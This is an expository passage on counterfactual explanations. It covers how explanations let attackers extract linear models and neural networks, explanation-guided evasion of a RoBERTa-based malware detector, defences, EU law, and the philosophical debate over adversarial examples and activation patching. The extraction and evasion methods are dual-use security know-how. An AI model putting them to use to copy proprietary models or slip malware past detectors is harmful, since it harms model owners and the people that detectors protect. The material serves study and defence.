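The gains on real data are modest, and the Adult data shows no significant gain by this measure. A second measure, which compares the whole distribution of counterfactuals with the real data, shows a 34% improvement on Adult, but its result for digits is too uncertain to interpret.

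The new networks were also much more robust to single-step and repeated gradient attacks. As the attacks grew stronger, the ordinary networks' accuracy sometimes fell almost to zero, while the new networks stayed far more accurate. Accuracy on unaltered data was mostly unchanged. One drawback was that many counterfactuals that needed only small edits disappeared. When the search could not change certain protected features, such as age, the average edit became 18% larger on the credit card data and 35% larger on digits, although it became smaller on most other datasets.

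*Counterfactual Training* reports its best results when the search used during training was designed to be faithful to what the model had learned. Searching through a variational autoencoder usually improved results less and more often made the final counterfactuals less plausible. The paper attributes this to the autoencoder's influence on the edits. If the autoencoder keeps the search among realistic inputs, the search can miss unrealistic ones that the model wrongly accepts, and training then cannot correct them.

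## What an explanation gives away to an attacker

Wachter and colleagues favoured counterfactual explanations partly because a company could give them without disclosing its algorithm. But if the model is linear, a single counterfactual can reveal the whole model. The refused loan applicant's closest alternative under L2 is (0.581, 0.710, 0.595). Subtracting her values from it gives changes in the proportions 2 : −1 : 0.5, which match the bank's three weights. The alternative also lies on the decision boundary, which fixes the constant. Anyone who sees this explanation can therefore predict the bank's decision on every other applicant.

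People copy models to avoid the cost of building their own, or to develop attacks on the copy that transfer to the original.

### Recovering a linear model

A linear score with n features has n weights and a constant. The table shows what the bank might tell the refused applicant and how many such answers are enough to recover the decision boundary.

| Answer | For this applicant | Answers needed |
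|---|---|---|
| Score | −1 | n + 1 |
| Gradient | (2, −1, 0.5) | 1, plus one score |
| Features ranked by gradient | income, debt, years | never enough |
| Closest L2 counterfactual | (0.581, 0.710, 0.595) | 1 |
| Closest L1 counterfactual | (0.7, 0.9, 0.5) | at most n + 1 |

One L2 counterfactual is enough to extract a linear model because the shortest path to the model's flat boundary and the weight vector are both perpendicular to that boundary. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* proves that one counterfactual is enough for any norm that is differentiable away from zero, which L1 and L-infinity are not. The L1 counterfactual shows only that no feature has a larger weight than income, and how much income this applicant needs.

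An outsider can work out the rest by comparing applicants. Someone with a debt of 0.9 and 0.5 for years employed needs an income of 0.7. If debt drops to 0.5, the required income falls to 0.5, so debt has half the weight of income. If debt stays at 0.9 and years employed rises to 0.9, the required income falls to 0.6, so years employed has a quarter of the weight of income. Three explanations were enough here. The guarantee of n + 1 includes one more, which the attacker uses to choose later queries so that no boundary point is redundant.

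These results assume exact counterfactuals and features that can take any value, so categorical features and approximate searches make recovery harder. But counterfactuals also reveal something about nonlinear models. If raising income by 0.5 is the smallest L1 change that wins the loan, the bank will refuse every version of the application whose changes from the original have absolute sizes that add up to less than 0.5. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) uses L2 counterfactuals to approximate convex decision boundaries with flat surfaces.

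For a linear model, ranking features by gradient gives the same order for every applicant, so an attacker learns nothing more from the rankings after the first query. Ranking by gradient times input reveals more, because the order also depends on the applicant's values. For example, if an applicant has a debt of 0.9 and debt ranks above income until income reaches 0.45, the attacker can infer that income has twice the weight of debt.

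### Copying a network from its gradients

The jumps in a ReLU network's gradient reveal its hidden units. The bank that counts either income or years employed uses the score max(2·x1, 0.8·x3) − x2. Its gradient is (2, −1, 0) for some applicants and (0, −1, 0.8) for others. The difference, (2, 0, −0.8), gives the weights of the bank's hidden test, since the bank counts income when 2·x1 − 0.8·x3 is positive.

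*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) turns this into an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer. The algorithm searches along a random line for the places where the gradient jumps, takes the change in the gradient at each jump as one unit's weights, and then solves a set of linear equations to find the signs. For a network with n inputs and h hidden units, the number of queries grows in proportion to h·log h and does not depend on n. Working from outputs alone takes about n times as many queries. The proof requires the units' weights to be linearly independent, so it does not cover networks with more hidden units than inputs.

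For other networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. The table compares the number of queries this took with the number needed to train a copy on outputs alone.

| Original network | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, one layer | 1 | 784 |
| Digits, convolutional | 10 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, same convolutional design | 100 | 10,000 |

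The advantage shrank to a factor of ten for VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger networks. Gradients helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11. They helped most when the attacker had no suitable images and queried with random noise. In that case, a copy of the convolutional digit network reached 84% accuracy with ten gradients, compared with 71% with 10,000 outputs.

Gradients reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, but the attacker still receives a similar amount of information. The gradient for one digit image contains 784 numbers, so ten gradients contain 7,840, while 1,000 outputs of ten probabilities each contain 10,000. Gradients are therefore most useful to an attacker when the provider limits queries or charges for them.

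### Copying a model from its counterfactuals

In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained small neural networks on the Adult, COMPAS and credit card default data. Their attacker submits records, receives a decision and one counterfactual for each, and trains a copy of the network on both. They measured fidelity, the share of test records on which the copy and the original agree. For comparison, they trained another copy on decisions alone, using every record in a larger pool. In the results below, the attacker knows what typical records look like but not the network's architecture.

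| Data | Fidelity, 250 explanations | Fidelity, 1,000 explanations | Fidelity, decisions only | Decisions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 92.2% | 94.9% | 81.3% | 8,059 |
| COMPAS | 90.1% | 93.4% | 85.0% | 1,192 |
| Credit card default | 97.5% | 98.0% | 88.5% | 4,948 |

The comparison probably overstates what the explanations add. About 76% of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, and about 78% of the credit card customers did not default. The decision-only copies predicted the true outcomes with 76.1% and 77.9% accuracy, which they could have scored by always giving the more common answer, so they may have learned little else. Counterfactuals avoid this problem because each one adds an example of the opposite decision, as Aïvodji and colleagues point out, but an attacker with thousands of decisions could also balance the two classes before training. COMPAS is a better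 test because its decision-only copy was nearly as accurate as the original, and 250 explanations still beat 1,192 decisions by five percentage points.

Knowing the kind of data helped an attacker more than knowing the network. On the Adult dataset, an attacker who made up records at random reached only about 85% fidelity with 1,000 explanations. Receiving several different counterfactuals per query increased fidelity, but Wachter and colleagues recommended giving applicants several.

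### Evading a detector

An explanation can also help an attacker get past a detector without copying it, by showing which features to change. *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) tests this on a malware detector built on the language model RoBERTa, which receives a graph of the paths a program can take. The explanation-guided attack succeeded almost 100% of the time on a small dataset and 94% on a larger one.

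These rates show that the detector is vulnerable, but not how much the explanations contributed to the attack. The attacker also had full access to the model and could compute explanations without the provider's help. To measure the danger of publishing explanations, an experiment would have to give two attackers the same permitted edits and number of queries, but give explanations to only one.

Withholding explanations offers limited protection even when the attacker can't see inside the model. *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025) notes that some explanation methods need only the model's outputs, so an attacker can run them too. A published attribution therefore mainly saves the attacker queries, such as the one per word that TextFooler makes to rank words by importance. In Yoo and colleagues' comparison of text attacks, such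 a ranking sometimes added almost nothing to the success rate.

### Limiting what an explanation discloses

The simplest defence is to blur the explanation, but this may not work. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between plain gradients and averages over noisy copies of the image, even with the settings that gave the best-looking maps. Rounding can fail too. If the bank rounds the applicant's L2 counterfactual to one decimal place, it becomes (0.6, 0.7, 0.6) and the change becomes (0.4, −0.2, 0.1), which by chance has exactly the right proportions.

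Random noise hides more, but an attacker can average it out over many similar queries, and it can make the advice wrong. If the bank shifts every value by up to 0.05, some applicants who follow the explanation will be refused again. To prevent this, the bank would have to add a safety margin, which means asking applicants for larger changes. The margin itself gives little protection. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* shows that an attacker who knows the margin's size can make up for it with at most one ordinary decision per counterfactual.

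If the bank chooses L1 instead of L2, the applicant loses nothing, because the explanation becomes easier to read. For a linear model with 100 features, this choice raises the number of explanations an attacker may need from one to 101, but that helps only if the bank also limits queries.

Aïvodji and colleagues doubt that monitoring queries would stop their attack, because it needs few queries, they look like ordinary requests, and the attacker can spread them over several accounts. Their argument is convincing for an online service that explains any record a user types in, but less so for a bank that checks identities and explains only decisions on real applications. At such a bank, 250 queries would require 250 applicants, although those applicants could pool their explanations.

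A bank can also limit counterfactuals to features that people can change and must document. Requiring documents makes it harder to get a loan with a false entry, but it does not keep the model secret. If the bank never suggests changing years employed, the applicant's L2 counterfactual is (0.6, 0.7, 0.5), which still reveals the relative weights of income and debt. A second explanation, for someone with a different number of years employed, reveals the remaining weight. In general, if k of the n features can change, n − k + 1 well-chosen L2 counterfactuals are enough to recover a linear model.

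This restriction also hides information that the public may need. In the law school example, the counterfactuals exposed the network's use of race because they altered a feature that no student can change. A bank that explained its decisions only by income and debt could use race without revealing it.

### What European law requires

Companies in the European Union can't simply withhold explanations to protect their models. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a woman whose credit had been assessed automatically. A mobile operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because the assessment rated her credit as too poor. The assessment company had given her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and it argued that trade secrecy allowed it to tell her nothing more.

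The GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that this is a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the person can understand and contest the decision. She must be able to see which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

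A counterfactual can be enough in some cases. For profiling of this kind, the Court said that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell the woman in the case how far a variation in her data would have changed the result, but it left that judgment to the Austrian court. A single L1 counterfactual might still fall short. If the bank told our applicant only that she needed an income of 0.7, she would not learn that it also used her debt and years employed. Deliberately adding noise also looks risky, because the explanation has to describe what the company actually did.

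If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The judgment still gives models some protection. An expert in the case had wanted the company to disclose its formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after the woman's own, which would have helped someone copy the model. Under the judgment, a court can examine such material without passing all of it on. The judgment also does not require companies to answer unlimited hypothetical queries, which the experiments on copying models relied on.

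*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, in the text published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It can apply even when an employee makes the final decision, but not where other EU law already provides it. The article does not specify a form of explanation or mention trade secrets, though it allows for exceptions in other laws. The European consumer organisation BEUC's position paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

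The date when the right takes effect is less clear. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended *Article 113*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not include Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, and Article 86 depends on that classification.

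## Does a minimal edit explain the model or exploit it?

People call an edit an explanation when an adviser suggests it and an attack when a fraudster uses it, even if the numbers are the same. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call this the explanatory divide. It suggests an argument against counterfactual explanations:

1. The same search produces both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples.
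2. Adversarial examples do not explain a model's decisions.
3. Therefore, counterfactuals do not explain them either, unless something other than the search makes the difference.

For linear models, counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples provably come from the same search. A defender of counterfactual explanations must therefore either find something other than the search that makes only counterfactuals explanatory, or accept that adversarial examples also explain the model.

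Wachter and colleagues adapted a condition from the philosophy of knowledge, "If q were false, S would not believe p", and proposed that q then explains S's belief in p. The condition concerns only what S believes, which need not be true. In their example, someone trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, even if the trust is foolish. By the same standard, a faint pattern of noise explains why a network labels a panda as a gibbon, because the network would not have done so without the noise.

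Still, a viewer learns almost nothing about pandas, gibbons or the network from the noise, while the statement "you needed an income of £45,000" is immediately useful.

### Distance and possible worlds

Wachter and colleagues thought that adversarial attacks use the wrong distance measures, which spread small changes over many features. Browne and Swift agree that such edits make poor explanations, but point out that one-pixel attacks change a single, visible feature and are no better as explanations.

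The other difference Wachter and colleagues proposed is realism. A counterfactual should describe a world that is possible as well as close to the actual one, but attacked images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that researchers would have to characterise that space better before counterfactuals could reliably explain decisions about images.

Browne and Swift reply that some attacks still work after someone prints the image and photographs it with a cheap camera. Attacked images therefore exist in the world, and an attacker may plant them there. This shows the images are physically possible, but not that they are realistic in the sense Wachter and colleagues need. Browne and Swift grant that such specific noise is unlikely to arise by chance.

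A loan application is a better counterexample. A form that lists two invented pets is an attack, but it is also a realistic input, because it looks just like an honest form from someone who owns two pets.

### Features that mean something to people

Browne and Swift answer that the features in a counterfactual explanation mean something to the person who receives it. People already reason about loans in terms of income and about university places in terms of grades, but nobody reasons about buildings in terms of the redness of one pixel. A meaningful feature doesn't have to be a legitimate basis for a decision. A counterfactual that changes a job applicant's race explains the decision and gives a reason to reject that decision.

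One proposal is to explain image classifiers with counterfactuals about the network's hidden units. In an invented example, a unit that usually responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32. If it had been 0.87, the network would have labelled the image "car" instead of "building". This works only if hidden units have stable meanings. Researchers have found a unit that responds to many kinds of sports ball, but also one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

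Freiesleben objects that attacks also exist for tables of data, where every feature has a meaning. One such attack changes the features that experts consider irrelevant to the decision. Meaningful features therefore do not prevent an attack, but Browne and Swift wanted to know what makes an edit explanatory. The two invented pets deceive the bank, but anyone who studies the edit also learns that the bank takes pets into account, so the same edit can be both an attack and a good explanation.

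### Misclassification

Freiesleben argues that the main difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples is that only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. He imagines a classifier that correctly labels every input that has a true label. For a handwritten 3, the search for a minimal edit might return a similar-looking 9, which the classifier correctly labels as a 9. This classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two concepts cannot be the same.

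The thought experiment proves that the concepts differ, but the definition does not cover many inputs. Freiesleben accepts that only inputs with a true label can be adversarial. Experts would disagree about how to label some shapes between a 3 and a 9, and the smallest edit that changes a very good classifier's prediction is likely to produce one of these shapes. Attackers also use meaningless images that a network confidently assigns to a class. These images have no true label, so the definition excludes them, although researchers commonly call them adversarial examples.

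The definition is harder to apply to loans, because it attaches the true label to the input itself. Suppose one applicant earns 0.7 and would repay, while another earns 0.2, writes 0.7 on the form and would default. If their other entries match, the bank's model receives the same three numbers from both. Approving the first applicant is correct and approving the second is a mistake, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether the input is adversarial.

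Suppose the refused applicant would have repaid the loan, and the bank approves her after she falsely reports two pets. She has deceived the bank, but its decision is now correct, so her form is not an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition.

A prediction that a picture shows a tennis ball can be checked against the picture. Browne and Swift argue that when a bank uses a prediction to decide who gets credit, there is no truth outside the decision to check it against. This goes a little too far, since the bank can observe whether the people it approves repay. But it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and approval can itself affect repayment, for example if the loan pays for training that leads to a better job.

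Freiesleben acknowledges that he has not formalised misclassification, and suggests using causes instead of labels. An adversarial example would then be a small change to a causally irrelevant feature that unjustly affects the prediction. This definition handles the pets example well, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. It would handle a false income only if the causal model also distinguished a person's income from the number on the form. He warns that such models are very hard to obtain and may not be suitable for describing pixels at all.

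### The closest flip

Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual to be the closest input with a different decision, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. He considers this a lesser difference, but it matters because a more distant input can include changes that have no effect on the decision. If a counterfactual gives a woman a higher income and a different gender, gender seems to have affected the decision even if the model doesn't use it.

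Requiring the smallest edit rules out unnecessary changes only under some norms. Under L1 or L2, undoing any one change makes the edit smaller. If the original edit was the smallest that flips the decision, this smaller edit cannot flip it, so every change was necessary given the others. This argument fails under L-infinity, which measures only the largest change. The smallest edit for the refused applicant moves income, debt and years employed by 0.286 each. If the bank also records age but gives it no weight, the search can change age by up to 0.286 without making the edit any larger.

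Explanations are also more closely tied to one model than attacks are. An attacker can search for an edit on a copy of the model, because the attack succeeds as long as the edit also works on the original. But a counterfactual computed on a copy may not explain how the original behaves.

The same search method gives sensible advice about loans and nonsense about photographs. Freiesleben explains the difference by arguing that real images fill a tiny part of pixel space and that images of different classes lie far apart. Training therefore probably did little to determine the model's output for a nearby input with a different label. Loan data have few features and simpler relations between them, and designers often add constraints that keep the search among realistic applicants.

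He doubts that a better distance measure would solve the problem for images. Many attacked images look almost identical to the originals, so any sensible measure would count them as close. He suspects that the model has not learned the concepts that people use to tell objects apart.

### Training on attacked images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues challenge the assumption that attacks exploit meaningless quirks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature f is useful if it correlates with the label y (+1 or −1), so that the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful feature that is not robust helps the model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation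 with the label.

To test whether such features exist, they picked a random new class for each CIFAR-10 training image. They attacked each image until an ordinary network assigned it to the new class, then relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like the original photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested the network on clean photographs with correct labels.

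In another version, they moved all the images in a class to the same new class. If all dogs become "cats", for instance, a network that learns to recognise dogs by their visible shape will misclassify clean images. The table shows accuracy on the clean test images.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | A reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random new classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
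| Attacked images, one fixed new class for each old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so for the network to score higher, the noise must contain patterns that also occur in clean images of the target class. The result is more convincing when each original class is always assigned the same new class, because any visible trace of the original class then pushes the network towards the wrong answer.

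A published comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggests that the new network instead copies the old one from its outputs. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the result also holds when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one cannot be copying weights. If it copies the features the old network uses, that matches their original claim.

They conclude that no explanation of a model can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the model relies on features of this kind. A method that smooths the noise away hides something the model uses. On this view, many adversarial examples do explain the model, but in terms people cannot understand. The experiment supports this for attacks in aggregate, but it does not show that the noise in any single image reveals why the network gave that image its original label.

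### Edits that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that contain no such information. His search lowers the sum of two losses:

L(f, x′, target class) + the average of L(fᵢ, x′, true class).

Here f is the network under attack, and the fᵢ are ten networks he trained the same way from different random starting weights. The edit has to make f misclassify the input while the other ten still predict the true class. He then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, moving each class to the next one in the list.

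| Attack (L-infinity) | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy on clean images after training on the attacked ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The last figure is below chance because the new network learned to match the visible shapes to their wrong labels. When Nakkiran graded it on the shifted labels, its accuracy was 75.9%.

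He also constructed a task that has no fragile features to learn. The images are all black (−1) or all white (+1), with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 that had fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training labels changed its prediction on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data, so memorising the wrong labels seems to have caused the weakness.

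Ilyas and colleagues had not claimed that every adversarial example uses real patterns. Nakkiran's edits do not transfer to other models, and a model trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues welcomed this result as further evidence that attacks transfer when they use real patterns.

### How common each kind is

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, replicated both experiments and measured how often ordinary attacks produce each kind of edit. They attacked one ResNet-50 and checked how much the same edits changed the average output of four others, trained the same way from different starting weights. They scaled the change so that 1 is the typical difference between two clean images of the classes involved. A value near 0 means the edit exploits a bug, a weakness specific to the attacked network.

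The share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1 was 39.6% with a budget of 3/255 per pixel, 14.5% with 5/255, and 0.2% with 8/255. Larger attacks thus mostly use patterns that all the networks have learned, while many small ones exploit flaws in a single network. The measure relies on networks trained in the same way learning similar boundaries, and Crawford and colleagues note that this may not hold for some architectures and datasets.

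Freiesleben requires an explanation to use the smallest edit that changes the model's output, so that every change in the explanation is necessary. But Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that the smallest such edits are the most likely to exploit bugs. An engineer looking for flaws in one network may want those edits, while someone who wants to know which patterns a network has learned should probably look at larger ones as well.

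They also found a simple way to tell the two kinds of attack apart. When they randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured attacked images, as they had with images during training, 95.1% of ordinary attacks kept the attacker's label, while 85.7% of those built by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label. A bug of this kind therefore reveals little even about the network that has it, since shifting or recolouring the picture usually removes the effect.

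### Real patterns and artefacts

A pattern that generalises may still not reflect any property of the objects in the pictures. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, compares such patterns to lens flares. A flare can help predict where the light is coming from, but it is produced by the camera and isn't part of the scene. Scientists usually treat such artefacts as obstacles. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of the artefacts of deep learning before they can say which unreadable features are real.

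Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence alone doesn't show which description to apply to future emeralds. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution has given people a sense of similarity that favours useful categories such as green. Buckner points out that this justifies trusting human categories without proving that others are useless. A network may have found regularities that people would use too if they could see them.

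The relabelling experiment cannot distinguish regularities in the objects from artefacts, because the test images come from the same source as the training images. The watermarks on the "Granny Smith" photographs, for example, helped to predict the label but were not a property of apples.

Ilyas and colleagues measured a feature's usefulness only in supervised classification, where a network learns from labelled images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) counts a feature as truly useful only if it also helps under other ways of learning, and argues that non-robust features fail this stricter test. Even if a feature failed the test, an attack that exploits it would be just as informative about a supervised classifier that uses it.

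### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the edit shows a true dependence of the output on the input, whether that dependence holds for other inputs, and whether a person can use it.

An edit passes the first test, at least for that pair of inputs, if it flips the decision when someone runs the model. The other two tests distinguish edits that explain the model from edits that exploit it.

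| Edit | True of this decision | Holds for other inputs | What a person can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income raised from 0.2 to 0.7 | yes | yes, in a linear model | plan a new application |
| Two extra pets | yes | yes, if the model counts pets | deceive the bank, or report the flaw |
| Race changed in the law school example | yes | for some students | contest the decision |
| Ordinary attack on a photograph | yes | often, as a pattern | little, without further analysis |
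| Attack built to fool one network only | yes | rarely | show that the network has a flaw |

The argument against counterfactual explanations is therefore too hasty. Adversarial examples do explain something, because they show facts about the model. But those facts are usually not in a form that people can use, and sometimes they apply to only one image. A counterfactual explanation can have the same problems, and the search that produces it does not check for them.

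### Improving the applicant or only the score

Even a true, general and usable edit can be bad advice. Suppose a model gives higher scores to loan applicants with more pets, although pets don't help people repay. An applicant who needs two more pets for approval can buy them, report them truthfully and get the loan, but feeding them leaves her with less money for repayments.

In 2023, Gunnar König, Timo Freiesleben and Moritz Grosse-Wentrup argued that recommending such actions amounts to advising applicants to fool the model. They distinguish acceptance, where the model's decision changes, from improvement, where the applicant becomes more likely to repay. Their method uses causal knowledge to find actions that lead to improvement, and pairs them with a decision system that stays accurate after people have acted, so applicants who improve can also expect approval.

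In a later paper, from 2025, König and other colleagues consider what happens when many people follow the same advice and the bank retrains its model. Suppose that 90% of applicants with three pets repay, compared with 60% of the others, and that the bank lends to groups with a repayment rate of at least 80%. If 100 people from the second group buy pets and join 100 original owners, 150 of the 200, or 75%, will repay, so the retrained model will refuse them all, including the original owners. König and colleagues warn that advice can become invalid in this way when it involves features that do not cause the outcome, and they recommend acting only on features that do.

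If higher income causes people to repay more often, advice to earn more should be much more likely to remain valid after the model is retrained. Even so, Freiesleben notes that an applicant may need five years to reach the required salary, and by then she will be older and may face a different model.

Good advice and a good explanation can therefore conflict. The counterfactual about pets is bad advice, but it describes the current model accurately, and an auditor needs to see it.

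### Edits inside a network

Browne and Swift hoped to explain decisions by changing hidden units instead of pixels. Interpretability researchers use a similar method called activation patching. They run the network on two inputs, copy some internal values from the first run into the second, and see whether the second output changes to match the first. If it does, they infer that those values carry the relevant information. They can also copy a single direction, which is a weighted combination of several units.

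In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that this inference can fail. A patch can change the output by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. A toy bank with three hidden units shows how:

- Unit 1 stores the applicant's income, but no later step reads it.
- Unit 2 is 0 for every real applicant, but the output would count it double.
- Unit 3 also stores income, and the output reads it.

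The score is 2·(unit 2) + (unit 3). An applicant with income 0.2 has the hidden values (0.2, 0, 0.2) and a score of 0.2. One with income 0.8 has (0.8, 0, 0.8) and a score of 0.8.

Now suppose a researcher patches the direction that gives equal weight to units 1 and 2. Along this direction, the second applicant differs from the first by (0.3, 0.3, 0). Adding this to the first applicant's values gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a score of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, the same as the second applicant's. The researcher might conclude that the bank reads income from this direction, but the patch did not change unit 3, which determines real applicants' scores. It used the difference in unit 1, which has no effect on the score, to push unit 2 to a value it never otherwise takes.

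Patching the units one at a time exposes the error. Copying unit 1 or unit 2 alone leaves the score at 0.2, while copying unit 3 raises it to 0.8. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found the same effect in language models on two tasks, completing a sentence with the right name and recalling facts. They also described a case in which patching identified the right direction, and they did not reject the method in general.

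Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this notion of an illusion is too broad, because it also applies to explanations that most researchers would find intuitive and desirable. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their patches. Almost any direction in a wide layer has some component that later steps ignore, so finding one does not by itself show that a patch is misleading.

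The toy bank example holds however that dispute is resolved. The bank's score would rise if unit 2 rose, so the patch reveals a real dependence, as noise on a photograph does. But no real applicant activates unit 2, so the patch does not show how the bank tells real applicants apart.
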